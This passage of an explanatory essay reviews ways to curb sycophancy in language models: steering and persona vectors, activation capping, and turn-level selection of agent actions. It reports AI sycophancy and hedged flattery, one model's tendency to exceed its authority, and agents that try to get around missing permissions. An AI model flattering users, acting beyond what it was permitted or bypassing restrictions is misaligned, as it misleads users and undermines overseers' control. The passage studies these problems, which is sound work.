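Subtracting the persona vector removed about two fifths of the sycophancy and hardly affected general ability. Perin and colleagues' method, training-free task vectors, removed more than four fifths. It uses the same kind of direction to compute a small change to some of the weight matrices, so that the changed weights themselves shift the activations away from sycophancy. An operator who keeps a copy of the change can reverse it exactly. The method contradicts the premise that only training produces new model weights, although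 the evidence comes from its inventors and a language model scored the sycophancy.

Steering also reduced sycophancy in other tests, though these measured it in different ways. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a reduction in all 30 configurations tested, usually a larger one where the model had been more sycophantic to begin with. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that had not been made to reduce sycophancy. They took existing vectors for the characters of a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate and applied them to philosophical questions with two possible answers. On average, these achieved 68 per cent of a purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 and 98 per cent in Qwen 3.

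Those percentages make the change sound better than it is. In Gemma 2, the sceptic vector lowered the share of answers that matched the user's opinion from about 60 to about 50 per cent. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score around 50, but so would one that answered at random. In Qwen 3, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network. However, Kelkar and colleagues checked 16 factual claims, and Qwen 3 got all of them right when steered by either the sceptic or the judge vector.

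### What else steering changes

A feed's coefficient for replies multiplies only the predicted probability of a reply. A steering vector for sycophancy is much less exact, because the activations that differ between sycophantic and candid answers may also differ between agreement and disagreement in general. In Buchan's experiment, steering reduced a small Llama model's agreement with users on matters of opinion by 89 per cent, but it also reduced the model's agreement with true statements by 14 per cent. This happened even though the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently.

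Some of the flattery may also survive in another form. *Beacon* (2025) found that steering raised a model's accuracy on 45 questions from 67 to 76 per cent and reduced failures caused by emotional framing. But hedged sycophancy, which is agreement in more guarded language, rose from 27 to 64 per cent of failures. These percentages fit a rise from 4 cases to 7, which may be chance, but a test for obvious flattery would miss such a change.

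How much a steering vector reduces general ability depends heavily on the trait and on the rule for applying the vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that intervenes only when the activations seem to lack a desired trait. Steering for compassion largely preserved the abilities of a large Llama model, but steering for honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. This happened because the method misclassified neutral text as lacking honesty and changed answers that needed no correction.

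Steering a model too strongly makes its output incoherent. In Kelkar and colleagues' work, one vector at a high setting made Qwen 3 repeat "the truth that is the truth". The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes small experiments in which larger models had a narrower range of usable steering strengths. If this also holds for the biggest assistants, it would be a serious limitation.

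Adding more controls makes the problem worse. X's formula combines fifteen predicted reactions, and changing one coefficient leaves the other fourteen terms unchanged. But *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that combining more steering vectors degrades both the intended traits and the coherence of the text, and that none of the methods it compared avoided this. An operator could probably use one vector to reduce flattery, but not fifteen vectors at once.

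One way to limit side effects is to intervene only when the model leaves its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this with activation capping. It uses a direction that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters the model can play, and measures how far each activation h lies along it. If v is that direction, with length 1, and τ is the threshold, then

h becomes h + (τ − h·v) × v if h·v is below τ, and stays the same otherwise

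An ordinary answer above the threshold is left unchanged, whereas plain subtraction changes every answer. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set from English conversations did not transfer to other languages, so a worldwide service would need to calibrate and test thresholds for each language.

A little training can make steering much stronger. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained each vector on 400 instructions instead of computing it from averages, then added it to the activations in the same way. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 for producing the intended behaviour, compared with 0.17 for the best vectors computed without training. This method combines the two kinds of repair: the operator trains the correction once and can then turn it up, down or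 off at serving time. Most of this evidence comes from open models, and it provides little information about how the methods would work in assistants the size of ChatGPT.

### Using the vector during training

Developers can also use a persona vector to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They add the trait's vector during fine-tuning, then remove it before release. Fine-tuning on sycophantic examples normally changes a model's weights so that it produces sycophantic answers. If the vector is already pushing the activations towards sycophancy, the weights need to change less in that direction.

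Grant and colleagues tested this mostly with a malicious persona. After training on strongly malicious answers, an unprotected model scored 92 out of 100 for the trait and a protected one scored 33. They also measured how training pushed the network's activations and found that, with the vector, it pushed them away from the trait instead of toward it. The method could also reduce a trait that a model already had. A malicious model trained further on malicious examples scored 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

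The protection also interfered with harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote one set of malicious examples entirely in capital letters, a style that the protected model should still have learned. The model used capitals only about half as much as an unprotected one when the protection was set to a strength that left maliciousness at roughly a third of the scale. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the maliciousness but also blocked the capitals.

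Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both versions on three small models. Subtracting the vectors at serving time reduced sycophancy and invented facts to below 6 per cent, and the answers stayed coherent in all but one case. For the training version, they added the vector while fine-tuning the models on sycophantic answers, and at the strongest setting sycophancy was still 28, 60 and 76 per cent. These results do not show that the serving-time version is better, because it started from ordinary models that had little of either trait, whereas the training version was tested against data designed to instil them.

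When Tang and colleagues varied the strength of the training version, MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points, but they did not run that test on the serving-time version. The training version also had side effects that MMLU does not measure. With the sycophancy vector, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one safety test, while its result on another ended where it had started. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

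The choice between the two versions is partly practical. A vector used in training requires no extra computation once the model is in service, and its effects are present in every product that uses the weights. A vector subtracted at serving time can reach users the same day and is easier to withdraw, but every server must apply it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering in general as precise, efficient and reversible, but often with weaker guarantees about a model's overall behaviour. Buchan's results suggest that steering is less precise than this for sycophancy.

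### Choosing an agent's actions

An agent carries out a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result, for instance by running commands on a computer. Best-of-n could in principle let it finish the task several times and keep the best attempt, but by then the agent has already acted in all of them. If the task is to send an email and the agent makes five attempts, it will have sent four unwanted emails as well as the best one.

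*TSR* (2026) illustrates the problem with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can't pull them back. Pushing a box into a corner early on ruins the attempt, and choosing among finished attempts doesn't prevent the bad push. *Agent Alpha* (2026) adds that complete attempts use a lot of resources and that the model can't use the mistakes in one attempt to improve another. In tests, developers can get around the problem by giving each attempt its own copy of the computer, or by returning to a saved state and trying something else. But a user usually has only one copy of their machine, and there is no saved state of the outside world to return to.

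Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, therefore tested selection before each action. The agent proposes several actions, a second model picks one, and the agent carries it out. The agent then sees the result and proposes new actions. This is more like ranking a feed than comparing complete attempts is, because the selection happens before the action is carried out.

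They tried it on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. With four proposals per turn, the large agent K2-Horizon's success rate rose from 73 to 78 per cent, and the smaller Qwen3.6's rose from 48 to 53. With eight, K2-Horizon did no better than with four, while Qwen3.6 reached 55 per cent. Both agents needed 40 to 50 per cent fewer turns, mainly because the selector rejected unproductive actions and favoured ones that combined several commands, but the models generated between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much text in total. The selectors were also stronger models than the agents, so part of the gain may come from their help rather than from having more proposals.

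Judging an action is much harder than judging an answer. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the method improves an agent if the chosen actions are, on average, at least as likely to lead to success as the agent's usual ones. X's ranker can score each post separately, but the value of an agent's action depends on all the actions that follow, so the selector has to predict how the rest of the task will go. With four proposals at each of 40 turns, there are more than a trillion trillion possible sequences, and the agent observes the outcome of only one.

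A selector might have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority, since an operator could instruct the selector to reject any action the user had not permitted. But small failure rates would still add up over a long task. If an agent exceeds its authority in 1 per cent of its actions, it will do so at least once in about a third of 40-action tasks. A selector that prevents nine tenths of these actions would cut the rate to 0.1 per cent of actions, but about 4 per cent of tasks would still include at least one.

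The proposals may also all fail at once, because they come from the same model in the same situation. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, all four may be attempts to get around that restriction. The selector would then need to be able to reject them all and ask the user. Bhandari and colleagues told their selectors to choose the proposal that made the most progress rather than the safest one. In the tasks they examined more closely, the share of runs with risky actions fell from 10 to 3 per cent for Qwen3.6 and rose from 3 to 4 per cent for K2-Horizon, but neither change was statistically significant.

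An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by delaying when an action takes effect. For example, a coding agent can make several versions of a change in separate copies of a program, and a scorer or a person can compare the finished versions before any reaches users. This also works for a draft contract or a travel plan, but not when the agent has to negotiate with a supplier or make a payment to find out what happens next.
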